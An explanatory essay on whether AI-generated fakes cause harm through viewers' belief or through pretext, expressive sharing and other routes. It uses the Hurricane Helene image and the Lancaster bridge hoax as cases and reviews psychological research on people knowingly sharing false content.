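# Does harm from synthetic media require belief, or only a pretext?

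## What belief and pretext mean here, and where each could matter

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. The usual worry is that viewers will believe a fake records something real and act on that belief. Labels and fact-checks address this worry by telling people what is fake. But people also share fakes they doubt, react to fakes they know are fake, and cite fakes to justify what they already wanted to do. If much of the harm happens in these ways, labels and fact-checks will prevent less of it than one would hope.

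In early October 2024, days after Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the south-eastern United States, a picture of a crying girl in a boat, holding a puppy, spread across social media. Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) notes that some captions placed her in North Carolina, where the storms and floods had killed at least 100 people. The girl does not exist. The US fact-checker PolitiFact compared several versions of the picture and found that the boat, the child's shirt and the dog's markings differed between them.

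Huo (2024) reported in NPR's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* that some posts with the picture drew millions of views, and that many Republicans used it to attack the Biden administration's response to the disaster. Users of X then attached a community note, a correction that readers write and rate, warning that the image was probably artificial. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, deleted his post, but Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, kept hers. She wrote that she did not know where the photo came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter". Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy caught in Hurricane Helene* reports that she was leaving it up because "it is emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

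The technology site 404 Media concluded in *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* that some people understood the image was artificial and did not care, because it "captures a vibe that is useful to them politically". Kremer's own words support a slightly weaker claim, since not knowing where a photo came from is different from thinking it fake. She had also posted the picture, with the words "My heart hurts", before she defended keeping it up. Her case is good evidence that a correction can fail to make someone withdraw a fake, but not that she would have posted the picture had she known from the start that it was fake.

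### Terms

A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a person doing or saying something they never did, or an event that never happened. Usage varies, and Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, limit the term to video in which machine learning has blended or generated human faces and bodies. They coined "cheap fake" for manipulation done with simpler tools or none, including slowed or sped-up footage, lookalikes, Photoshop, and real footage of one event passed off as another. A cheap fake is therefore misleading media made without AI, and a genuine photograph with a false caption qualifies.

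The European Union's legal definition of a deep fake requires that the content could deceive. Under the EU's AI Act, a deep fake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event and "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented flood victim can qualify. The test for deception is whether the content could mislead the audience that the publisher can reasonably foresee, including children or others who are easier to fool, regardless of the maker's intention. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cartoon of a historical event both fall outside the definition.

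Openly artificial images are synthetic media whose style or label makes clear that they do not record an event. They can still be political. Huo recounts that after Donald Trump and JD Vance amplified baseless claims that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, AI pictures of Trump cuddling cats and ducks flooded X. Few viewers are likely to have mistaken them for news photographs.

A person's credence in a claim is how likely they think it is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Believing a claim means giving it a credence well above one half, though there is no sharp line, and people often act on much lower credences. A pretext is a reason someone gives in public for an act or attitude that mainly has another cause. The reason may be true, as when an employer who wants to fire a worker for joining a union cites a morning when the worker really did arrive late.

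The claim that someone believes also needs pinning down. A person looking at the girl and the puppy might believe any of these:

- This girl sat in this boat after Helene.
- Children suffered in the floods.
- The government failed the victims.
- Many people on my side are angry about this.

Only the first of these is a belief that the depicted event happened, and it is the only one that an "AI-generated" label contradicts. Children may have suffered whatever the picture's origin. Other people may also be angry, and thousands of indignant reposts of a fake are some evidence that they are. The European Commission makes a related distinction between authenticity (how content came to be) and truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). Kremer stopped defending the picture's authenticity but kept defending something she took to be true.

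### From request to injury

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the life of a fake into creation, publication and consumption, where consumption includes "reacting to or acting on" what one sees. A Council of Europe framework for what it calls information disorder likewise separates the agent who makes or distributes a message from the person who interprets it, and covers what action, if any, that person took. Dividing the process further, into request, generation, posting, sharing, viewing, action and injury, makes it easier to see whose belief is involved.

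A fake from Lancaster, in north-west England, went through all of them. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture appeared online showing part of the city's Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge, in ruins. The bridge was intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped traffic over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. Thirty-two passenger and freight services ran late.

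**Request and generation.** Nobody has publicly identified the picture's maker. Two weeks after the event, the law firm commentary *When a fake photo stops the trains* (CMS, 2025) described the picture's origin as unverified and said no formal investigation was open. Whoever requested the picture knew it was not a photograph. Nearly every maker of a fake knows this, so a theory that harm requires belief cannot be about the maker's belief in the picture. The maker may still believe the broader claim that the picture illustrates. The person who requested the picture of the girl in the boat could have been certain that real children were in her position.

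**Posting.** The person who first posts a fake online may not have made it, but usually supplies the words that turn the picture into a claim. A picture posted with the words "Look what this image model can do" invites very different beliefs from the same picture posted with "North Carolina this morning." Check Your Fact's *Viral X Photo Showing A Young Girl Escaping Flood Water Is AI-Generated* (2024) reports that community notes traced the picture in the Helene case to patriots.win, a pro-Trump message board.

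People who share an image also vary in how far they believe it, and outsiders mostly have to guess. The Helene picture began to spread widely when the conservative writer Buzz Patterson posted it with the caption "Our government has failed us again". The activist Laura Loomer shared it with the words "so sad". Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the image had fooled Loomer and others. That is the natural reading, but someone who doubted the image and liked its message could have written the same words. People share things they doubt for several reasons, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies from a repost alone.

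**Viewing.** Most people who come across a fake only look at it. Several readers wrote to the fact-checkers at VERIFY to ask whether the pictures of the girl were real, which suggests they were unsure. View counts don't distinguish those readers from people who were sure either way.

**Action.** The viewers who mattered most in Lancaster were the rail staff with authority to stop trains. In a written answer to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) reproduces, the transport minister Lord Hendy stated that Network Rail treated the picture like any "unsolicited and unconfirmed report", such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff halted traffic and sent inspectors while they checked the claim against drivers' reports, CCTV and structural monitoring. Futurism instead described the rail officials as taking the picture "at face value", and a minister has some interest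 in making the railway look careful. Still, Hendy's account fits what the staff did, since staff convinced that a bridge had partly collapsed would have little reason to reopen it in ninety minutes without extensive repairs.

A sensible official should also behave this way. Let *p* be the probability the official assigns to the bridge being damaged, *C* the cost of stopping the trains, and *L* the loss if a train runs onto a broken bridge. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose the loss would be ten thousand times the cost of the delay. Any probability above 0.0001 then justifies stopping, so the official can think the picture is almost certainly fake and still halt every train. The real earthquake made the fake more effective because it made damage more likely before anyone had seen a picture.

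Some people act on a fake because of what they expect others to believe. AI images from the 2024 campaign showed the singer Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. Swift could not have believed them herself, but Huo reports that she later named the images, and "misinformation", among her reasons for endorsing Kamala Harris.

**Injury.** The passengers on the 32 services were delayed whatever they believed about the picture, which many of them may never have seen. The relevant measure at this stage is added harm, meaning the part of a harm that would not have happened without the particular fake. If the earthquake alone would have led Network Rail to close the bridge for a shorter check, the added harm is only the extra delay. Added harm is much harder to estimate for the Helene picture of the girl and the puppy, because critics of the administration had plenty of real suffering to point to, and nobody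 can observe how they would have spoken of it without the picture.

### Three strengths of the thesis

The strict version of the idea that fakes do harm by deceiving is that harm always requires someone to believe the depicted event happened. A looser version is that harm requires some false belief, though not necessarily that one. For example, a viewer might know that the girl is artificial and still come away with an exaggerated idea of how many victims the government abandoned. The claim that harm can occur with no false belief at all contradicts both versions.

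Philosophers who define disinformation have mostly treated false belief as essential to it. Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, finds this assumption in definitions by Luciano Floridi, Don Fallis and others, and rejects it on two grounds. The first is that a propagandist may only want to keep people from the truth. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the Kremlin and its affiliated outlets put out contradictory stories, including one about an attack by Ukrainian fighter jets and another about a failed NATO attempt on Vladimir Putin's plane. Nobody could believe all of these stories, but a viewer who gave up on finding out what had happened lost a true belief, or the chance to form one, without acquiring a false one.

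His other reason is that behaviour does not always follow belief. Some visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform roughly 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, cannot make themselves step onto it, even though they may sincerely say it will hold. The philosopher Tamar Gendler attributes this to an "alief", an automatic, emotionally charged association that can make people act against their beliefs. Harris argues that disinformation can also work through aliefs. Voters may reject an outrageous accusation against a candidate but still associate the candidate with it from then on.

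This argument shows that harm is possible without false belief, but gives little indication of how common it is. Harris concedes that there is little evidence of disinformation working through such associations, and notes that philosophers dispute whether aliefs are a distinct kind of mental state. He is also defining what disinformation is meant to do, whereas harm depends on its actual effects.

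It makes sense to class the Lancaster bridge case with deception, and to drop the requirement that anyone be convinced. On Lord Hendy's account, the officials never believed that the bridge had collapsed. They thought it might be damaged, which was a fair judgement on what they had. The case therefore at first looks like a counterexample to both the strict and looser versions of the deception view. But a defender of that view has a decent reply, which is that the picture stopped the trains by raising the officials' credence in something false. Reliable and timely word that the picture was a fake would have removed the reason for stopping them. For anyone choosing defences, this matters more than whether a credence of 0.01 counts as belief.

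Other harms would remain even if everyone knew the media was fake. The European Commission says that labelling a deep fake has no bearing on whether it is illegal child sexual abuse material, so the law forbids such an image even when every viewer knows it is synthetic. This example refutes the strict version as a universal claim, but examples cannot show how much of the total harm from synthetic media occurs without anyone being deceived.

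### Four routes to harm

Harm comes through **belief** when someone finds the depicted event credible enough to act on, and the act does damage. It comes through **influence without belief** when a fake changes the feelings, associations or other judgements of a person who knows it is fake. It comes through **pretext** when someone cites the fake as a reason for an act or attitude that mainly has another cause. **Depiction harm** is harm to the person or group shown that does not depend on any viewer being deceived.

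| Route | Who must believe the depicted event? | What else must be the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone in a position to act, at least to a small degree | Acting on the event, if it did not happen, does damage |
| Influence without belief | Nobody | The fake shifts a viewer's feelings, associations or other beliefs |
| Pretext | Nobody, though a believing audience helps | The person citing the fake expects others to accept it, or let it pass, as a reason |
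| Depiction harm | Nobody | The fake shows a real person or group that others can recognise |

One picture can cause harm by several routes at once. Loomer's followers may have believed the girl was real. Readers of the community note may have felt angrier at the government anyway, and a commentator who had blamed the administration for weeks may have found her a convenient illustration. The only route that the Helene picture rules out is depiction harm to an individual, because the girl did not exist.

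## Why people share images and stories they doubt

Amy Kremer kept the Hurricane Helene picture up because she thought it stood for real suffering. People can have reasons to share a post that have little to do with its authenticity, such as hurting an opponent or pleasing friends. If those reasons are strong enough, they may share it while thinking it is probably false, which is called knowing sharing. Expressive sharing means posting to show a feeling, a loyalty or an identity rather than to report a fact. The two often go together, but people can also express loyalty with stories they fully believe.

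### The decision as an inequality

A small model shows how doubt and sharing can coexist. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a person shares an item when

*a* · *p* + *s* > *c* · (1 − *p*) + *k*

- *p* is the person's credence that the item is true.
- *a* is the value of sharing something true, such as being the one who warned friends in time.
- *s* is the value of sharing the item whatever its truth.
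- *c* is the cost of being caught out if the item is false, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
- *k* is the effort of posting.

For someone who thinks an image has a one in five chance of being real, *p* = 0.2. If *a* = 1, *c* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.7. The person shares the image if *s* is 2, which makes the left-hand side 2.2, but not if *s* is 0.5, which makes it 0.7.

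Solving for *p* gives the credence a person needs before sharing, which is (*c* + *k* − *s*) / (*a* + *c*). With the same values of *a*, *c* and *k*, it falls quickly as *s* rises:

| Value of sharing whatever the truth (*s*) | The person shares if credence is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 |

At *s* = 2 the person shares the image at any credence above zero, and at higher values they share it even when certain it is fake. Learning that it is fake then doesn't change their decision unless it also changes another term. A public correction may well raise *c*, because it also reaches the sharer's followers.

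The model assumes that people consider how likely a story is to be true before posting it, but they may often not. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues attribute much sharing of false stories to inattention. People who would doubt a headline if asked about it don't stop to ask themselves, so they can hardly be said to share it knowingly. In the model, an inattentive person ignores both terms that contain *p* and shares whenever *s* is greater than *k*. With *s* = 1 and the other numbers as before, that person shares (1 against 0.5) but would hold back after considering *p* (1.2 against 1.7).

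The evidence is harder to interpret because the same motive can affect both *s* and *p*. Hatred of the other party, for example, could lead people to share more false stories by raising *s*. It could also raise *p*, because people sometimes sincerely come to believe what suits their side, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The resulting repost is the same in either case, and most research on these motives measures sharing, or stated willingness to share, without measuring how likely each person thought each item was to be true. Most of it also uses news headlines, usually with an illustrative picture, so applying the results to AI images takes some extrapolation.

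### Hostility and the wish for disorder

In *Partisan polarization is the primary psychological motivation behind political fake news sharing on Twitter* (2021), Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues linked survey answers from 2,337 American Twitter users to the news links those users had posted. People with more negative feelings toward the opposing party shared more false news, and the researchers concluded that partisans care more about whether a story is politically useful than about its quality.

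The data are valuable because they record what people posted rather than what they said they would post. But Marie and Petersen (2025), who reanalysed part of the same dataset in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, describe its limits. The polling company YouGov invited 27,000 users, and only a small minority completed the survey and gave a usable Twitter handle. "False news" meant any link to a site known to have published false stories, so some of the linked stories were presumably true. It is also impossible to tell from the posts whether a user believed a given story.

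A correlation between hostility and sharing false stories doesn't establish that hostility causes the sharing. Someone who spends hours a day reading partisan accounts may grow angrier at the other party and also come across more false stories to repost. Hostility and false sharing would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Sharing could also cause hostility, as when someone posts an attack, gets abuse in reply and comes to dislike the other side more. To find out whether hostility affects sharing, researchers need to change people's hostility and see whether their sharing changes too.

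In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues ran an experiment with 785 Americans who share political news on social media. Each participant played two rounds of a game with a supposed supporter of the other party, who decided how much money to send them. Any money sent would triple, and the participant would choose how much to give back. The other player was a computer program that sent $8 in both rounds to a random half of the participants and nothing to the rest. Participants then rated how likely they were to share a set of true and false headlines, from 1 to 6.

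Participants who met a generous opponent in the game reported a smaller gap between their feelings toward the two parties than participants who got nothing. The difference was 4.7 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with undoing roughly seven years of growth in American partisan hostility. But willingness to share false headlines did not fall. The estimate was a rise of 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.28. By comparison, participants were one point more willing to share a false headline that suited their own party than one that suited the other.

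This is decent evidence that a modest reduction in hostility between the parties would not reduce false sharing, but weaker evidence about large reductions. The interval includes a fall of 0.05 points, and if effects grow in proportion, reducing hostility by one standard deviation could still lower willingness to share by about a third of a point. In an earlier study of ordinary partisans, the same game changed feelings about three times as much. Two rounds with a generous stranger also may not affect what motivates committed partisans to post attacks.

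Calianos and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study in which Libby Jenke used a similar design to examine belief in misinformation. Jenke concluded that lowering hostility lowers belief. That conclusion depends on a statistical model that assumes no unmeasured factor influences both, and the data show no direct effect of the treatment on belief. Hostility therefore remains a plausible source of *s*, but its causal role is unproven.

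Some people may share rumours because they want disorder, whichever party suffers. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux measured this wish with an eight-item questionnaire in *The "Need for Chaos" and motivations to share hostile political rumors* (2023). Across eight American studies, people who scored high were more willing to share hostile rumours, even after the researchers accounted for partisanship. For someone who wants disorder, almost all the value of a rumour would lie in *s*, since a false accusation can cause as much turmoil as a true one.

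Need for chaos predicted sharing less strongly in the experiment by Calianos and colleagues. Among participants who had received no reminder about accuracy, the top third on the trait were 0.07 points more willing to share false headlines than the bottom third, a difference well within chance. The headlines were everyday partisan ones rather than rumours chosen for their hostility, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a wish for chaos explains the sharing of hostile rumours better than it explains the sharing of false claims in general.

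### Moral conviction

People who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong may feel a duty to spread the word. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* (Marie, Altay and Strickland, 2023) reports 12 online experiments on this, with 6,989 participants. In the basic version, Americans read news stories about divisive issues such as abortion and gun control and rated their willingness to share each one. They then gave their own position on each issue and marked any that was "of absolute moral importance" to them.

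In all the experiments, participants preferred to share stories that suited their own side. One experiment, with 806 participants, used six fabricated stories. Suiting the participant's side raised willingness to share by a standardised coefficient of 0.40, where zero would mean no difference, and this preference was stronger by 0.42 on issues that participants saw as moral issues. In another experiment, with 819 participants, the corresponding figures were 0.38 and 0.30. In an earlier experiment with fabricated stories, moral conviction had no clear effect on the preference until the researchers excluded two stories that attributed inflammatory remarks about abortion to Bernie Sanders and Mike Pence.

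The pattern is fairly robust, but its cause is unclear. The researchers couldn't randomly assign moral convictions, and they chose fabricated stories that test readers had rated between "somewhat inaccurate" and "somewhat accurate". Many participants may have found the ones that suited their views quite believable. Conviction could therefore be raising *p*, *s* or both.

The experiments with 806 and 819 participants also varied the circumstances of sharing. In the first, Marie and colleagues asked people to imagine posting from either an anonymous account or a traceable personal one. Overall willingness to share was about the same, although anonymity should have increased it if fear of embarrassment held people back. This may be because *c* is small for most people, or because anonymity lowers both *c* and *s*, since nobody earns praise for a post that can't be traced to them. The experiment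 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the experiment with 819 people, participants imagined sharing stories with people who either shared or opposed their position. Imagining an audience of opponents reduced their preference for fabricated stories that supported their own position only slightly, by 0.11.

### The audience

The audience mattered much more in a later pair of experiments. In the first, Marie and Petersen asked 1,735 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to imagine a Facebook group about a hobby such as a game or sport. A random half imagined that the group's members were strong Democrats, and the rest imagined strong Republicans. Everyone then rated how willing they were to share 24 political stories, some true and some false, and two neutral ones.

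Participants were more willing to share stories that suited their own party when the group supported that party too. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation for false stories and about a third for true ones. The group's politics had no detectable effect on willingness to share neutral stories, so a friendly group did not simply make people more willing to share any story.

This is better evidence for *s* than the research on hostility or conviction provides. Participants were assigned an audience at random and the stories were identical, so the groups probably believed them to a similar degree. A second experiment, with 1,637 people, supports this reading. Participants who were willing to share a story rated possible reasons for doing so. With a friendly audience, they gave more weight to winning its sympathy and praise (by 0.44 standard deviations) and slightly more to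 mobilising it (0.14). The weight they gave to the story being true did not change.

The second experiment also included a politically mixed group. People tended to be least willing to share congenial stories with opponents, more willing with the mixed group and most willing with allies. They seem both to hold back in front of opponents and to share more to please their own side. A friendly audience both raises *s* and lowers *c*.

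It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary social media. Participants read that if they posted what the group wanted to hear, "you know for sure that they will like you". Real users have to guess, and the blunt wording may explain why the effect was larger than in the earlier experiment by Marie and colleagues. In the second experiment, the effect was also smaller for false stories than for true ones. A friendly audience raised the share of people willing to post a congenial story by 17 percentage points if it was true and not hostile, but by only 6 points if it was false and hostile.

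The main reasons participants gave for sharing a story were that it was true, that it affirmed a moral conviction and that the audience could help check it. They rated social rewards as minor, with being liked and mobilising others averaging below the midpoint of the scale. People may not notice how much they want approval, or may not want to admit it, but the ratings are a reason for caution about assuming that people share every partisan post to win approval.

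Marie and Petersen also looked for the effect in real behaviour, using 1,308 of the Twitter users from the hostility study. The more users thought their followers shared their politics, the more links they posted to mainstream news that suited their side. The predicted number rose from about 8 at the lowest level of perceived agreement to about 48 at the highest. For false news, the result depended on which list of unreliable sites the researchers used. Users who thought their followers were more like-minded shared more false-news links that suited their side when measured with one list, but fewer with the other, though in the main model this second result just missed statistical significance. Users shared false-news links about 43 times less often than mainstream ones, so a few heavy sharers could easily change the result.

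People's stated intentions to share something are an imperfect guide to whether they will share it. Earlier research that Marie and Petersen cite found a correlation of 0.44 between the two for political headlines. Experiments that measure intentions are therefore informative, but a difference of a few percentage points in a survey may not appear on a real platform.

### Habit and outrage

Likes and comments can also train people, over time, to post. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) reports experiments with 2,476 participants. The 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40% of the false news shared. They also shared stories that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain by partisan hostility or loyalty.

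The inequality doesn't describe habitual sharing well. A person with a strong habit shares when a familiar cue appears, without weighing anything. Past rewards explain how the habit formed, but *s* for the particular post might be close to zero. If so, it would be wrong to infer that a person who reposts something they doubt wanted something from it.

Outrage gives people a more immediate reason to share. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 people. Links from unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Links that provoked more outrage were shared more, whether or not the source was trustworthy, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first.

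Someone who shares an article without opening it has barely tried to judge whether it is true. An angry person may want to condemn what the headline describes, and feel that doing so is worthwhile even on thin evidence. The platform data cannot show how much of this sharing comes from indifference to truth and how much from anger making a story seem more credible. The two may be even harder to tell apart with images, because a viewer takes in the whole picture at a glance and has no article to skip.

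### What sharers say about themselves

Perach and three co-authors (2023) contacted 2,300 Twitter users who had recently shared political stories that fact-checkers disputed, and asked them why they had shared the story and whether they had thought it correct at the time. Of the 59 people in the final analysis, 43 said they had believed the story, six said they had thought it false, and another six said its truth did not matter.

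Many people gave more than one explanation. Well over half mentioned political beliefs or a group they supported or opposed, about two in five took a moral stance, and more than a quarter mentioned humour. One user had liked the look of an image showing "a very pretty lady holding a gun, dressed in fatigues". Eleven people played down the harm. One of them had thought the story correct but added that if it wasn't, sharing it "wasn't that heinous", which in the model means the user put *c* close to zero.

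Only 2.6% of the people invited took part, and those who did were explaining themselves to researchers after the event. Someone who had knowingly spread a lie would have had good reason to ignore the invitation or claim an honest mistake. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of which kinds of motive exist than of how common each one is.

Perach's team then drew up 92 possible reasons for sharing political material and put them to 470 Americans who do so. The answers fell into six clusters. People gave high ratings to public-spirited reasons such as standing up for what is right, and very low ones to creating chaos or destroying other people. But the public-spirited cluster did not predict who admitted to having deliberately shared false political information. Three others did:

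- **Attacking or manipulating others.** Each one-point rise multiplied the odds of having knowingly shared something false by 1.82.
- **Entertainment.** The corresponding figure was 1.75.
- **"Awareness".** The figure was 2.00. This cluster combined the view that there is no harm in hearing people's opinions with a wish to balance media bias and expose secret plots.

The same three clusters predicted accidental false sharing, though less strongly, so they do not identify a separate group of liars. "Awareness" can justify sharing a claim that the sharer thinks is unlikely to be true. Someone who thinks a hidden plot has a 10% chance of being real may feel that others deserve to hear about it. That person does not need to believe the story, but still shares it because it might be true. In the model, this means a large *a* rather than a large *s*, and convincing evidence that the claim was false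 would remove the motive.

A fourth cluster, fighting false information, covered people who share a false item to expose or mock it. They knowingly share something false, but they say it is false, so counting them with people who pass off a fake as genuine would badly misdescribe both groups.

### How people excuse a falsehood they recognise

People can feel less guilty about sharing something false if they find the falsehood forgivable. Effron and Helgason (2022), in *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, distinguish believing misinformation from condoning it, which means recognising that it is false but morally excusing it. Their main example is the claim by Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's press secretary, that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest crowd in history. Among Americans who recognised that the claim was false, Trump's supporters thought it less unethical than his opponents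 did. Democrats are similarly lenient about falsehoods that favour their own side.

*When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) studied how voters justify this leniency. Six online surveys between 2018 and 2023 asked more than 3,900 American voters about false statements by politicians including Trump, Joe Biden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One was Biden's suggestion that people vaccinated against COVID-19 could not spread the disease. Kim's summary, *When facts don't matter* (2024), reports that Biden's supporters knew the statement was inaccurate but still considered it important for American priorities. Voters in both parties cared more about such "moral truth" when they liked the politician, and more about strict accuracy when they did not. Ethan Poskanzer, a co-author, told the University of Colorado Boulder that people see this misinformation as "supporting political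 goals that they believe in".

Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen was a partial exception. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements* that people who had voted for him in 2016 were more likely to treat this claim as based on objective evidence. Kim, however, describes supporters who conceded that it lacked evidence but valued it as a way of saying that the political system is stacked against them. Both groups may well exist. A politician who repeats a claim to a large following can rely on some people to believe it and on others to excuse it.

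These surveys support a somewhat weaker conclusion than "voters knowingly back lies". A voter who agrees that a statement lacks objective evidence may still suspect that it is true. Calling a statement important is also an easy way for respondents to show support for their side, and it doesn't commit them to repeating the statement. The samples were not nationally representative, and Davis notes that the researchers' way of measuring justifications was new.

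The forgiving voter often does believe the gist, the general message that a false detail conveys. Langdon, Helgason and colleagues argue in *It's not literally true, but you get the gist* that people tolerate and deliberately spread misinformation partly because they accept its gist. The gist of Spicer's claim was that Trump was hugely popular, which a supporter could believe while knowing the crowd had not set a record. The gist of the Helene picture is that children suffered in the flood.

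The inequality allows for this. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the gist and puts a value of 2 on spreading it if it is true. The gist then adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to *s*. Even if *s* has no other source, and the other numbers are as before, the left-hand side is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 and the right-hand side is 1.7, so the person shares an image that they think is 80% likely to be fake. Proof that the image is artificial lowers *p* but may not change their confidence in the gist.

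Imagination can make a gist more convincing. In experiments that Effron and Helgason review, participants read political claims and were clearly told that fact-checkers had found them false. A random half of each sample then imagined how a claim could have been true, or how it might become true. For Spicer's claim, they might imagine that better weather would have brought out a bigger crowd. Doing this did not reliably affect people's ability to tell fact from fiction, but those who did it judged the falsehood less unethical to spread, felt less inclined to punish the speaker and reported stronger intentions to like or share it.

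The effect was larger when the falsehood suited the participant's politics. One possible reason is that people imagine alternatives to reality that justify the moral judgements they already prefer, as Effron (2024) argues in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*. A supporter can imagine that better weather would have drawn a larger crowd, while an opponent can think of reasons why the crowd would have stayed small anyway.

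A realistic AI image might leave viewers with less of this imagining to do, since it shows in detail an event that could have happened. These experiments used written claims, so this is a guess. It would fit Kremer's defence of the Helene picture, since nobody doubted that a child could have been in that position.

Repetition also softens moral judgement. In experiments described by Effron and Helgason, participants saw clearly labelled fake headlines and correctly identified them as false, but rated a headline as less unethical to publish or share if they had seen it earlier in the session. This is probably because a headline provokes less anger after the first encounter. The effect of repetition was weaker when people were asked to judge by reason rather than feeling, but the effect of imagining that a claim could have been true was not significantly weaker.

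Participants who found a headline less unethical were also less inclined to criticise an acquaintance for sharing it. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people who share a fake that has already been shared in their group several times will face less criticism than the first person who shared it, even when everyone in the group knows it is fake.

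## How much false content is shared knowingly

Some people admit to sharing content they think is false, but it is hard to find out how often people do this knowingly. A repost does not show what the sharer believed, and people asked afterwards may not give accurate answers. They may deny having had doubts to avoid looking dishonest, or may have forgotten what they thought when they shared the content. They may also claim to believe something they don't in order to support their side, which political scientists call expressive responding. Researchers therefore can't use survey answers alone to distinguish people who pretend to have believed a fake from people who were deceived by it.

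Different percentages are also easy to confuse. "15% knowing" could mean that 15% of people sometimes share false items knowingly, that 15% of shares of false items are knowing, or that knowing sharers account for 15% of the views. These figures can differ widely. If one person in seven knowingly shares a falsehood once a year, and everyone shares one by mistake every week, knowing shares make up well under 1% of all shares of falsehoods.

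### Asking people directly

For *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023), Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues surveyed 2,001 Americans in mid-2022. Fourteen per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media although they believe it "may be false".

Agreeing with the statement is a weaker admission than it sounds. Someone who shares a story they think is 80% likely to be true also believes that it may be false. The statement would cover people who post a rumour to ask whether anyone can confirm it, and it doesn't measure how often people do any of this. Littrell and colleagues write that agreement reflects, at best, "a carefree disregard for the truth" and, at worst, deliberate deception.

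The true figure could be higher than 14%, because people who spread falsehoods may also lie about it in a survey. It could also be lower, because some respondents may agree with any statement or enjoy giving outrageous answers. If such people made up only 3% of the sample, they could account for a fifth of the admissions. The people who agreed with the statement were more likely to say that they had been mean to others online "just for kicks", that they wanted to run for office and that they felt warmly toward the far-right Proud Boys and Vladimir Putin. They also reported more protesting, election volunteering and attendance at political meetings. Littrell and colleagues take such correlations as a sign that the question measures what it is meant to, since theories of why people spread falsehoods predict many of them. But respondents who agree with everything or give outrageous answers for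 fun would produce much the same pattern.

Asking people about a particular post they shared is more informative. About one in ten of the sharers who answered Perach's team admitted they had thought the story was false, but very few of those invited took part.

### Asking about accuracy before sharing

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found a way to estimate how much false content people share knowingly without asking them whether they do it. They first showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. A randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and a second group said whether they would consider sharing it. Of the false headlines that suited participants' politics, the first group rated 18% as accurate, while the second would have considered sharing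 37%. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

The difference may overstate how much sharing was knowing, because nobody answered both questions. The Republicans who were willing to share the caravan story were not prompted to consider whether it was true, and some of them might have rejected it after a moment's thought.

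A later experiment in the same paper separated these possibilities. A control group saw 24 headlines and said how likely they were to share each one on Facebook. The other participants did the same, but rated each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding. This second group had to consider accuracy, so Pennycook and colleagues attributed any drop in the sharing of false headlines to the removal of inattention. They then grouped the false headlines that these participants still shared by how the sharers had rated their accuracy.

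Let *F*₀ be the fraction of false headlines that the control group was likely to share, and *F*₁ the fraction that the group rating accuracy was likely to share. Let *b* be the proportion of these remaining shares in which the sharer had rated the headline accurate. The shares due to each cause are then:

- inattention: (*F*₀ − *F*₁) / *F*₀
- confusion, meaning mistaken belief: *b* × *F*₁ / *F*₀
- preference, meaning knowing sharing: (1 − *b*) × *F*₁ / *F*₀

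| Cause | Share of false sharing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 51.2% | 38.4% to 62.0% |
| Confusion | 33.1% | 25.1% to 42.4% |
| Preference | 15.8% | 11.1% to 21.5% |

MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?* gives the rates behind these figures. The control group was willing to share about 30% of false headlines, compared with about 15% among people who rated the headlines' accuracy. Of every 100 false headlines, the people in the second group would have shared roughly ten that they rated accurate and five that they rated inaccurate. Those five are about 16% of the 30 that the control group would have shared.

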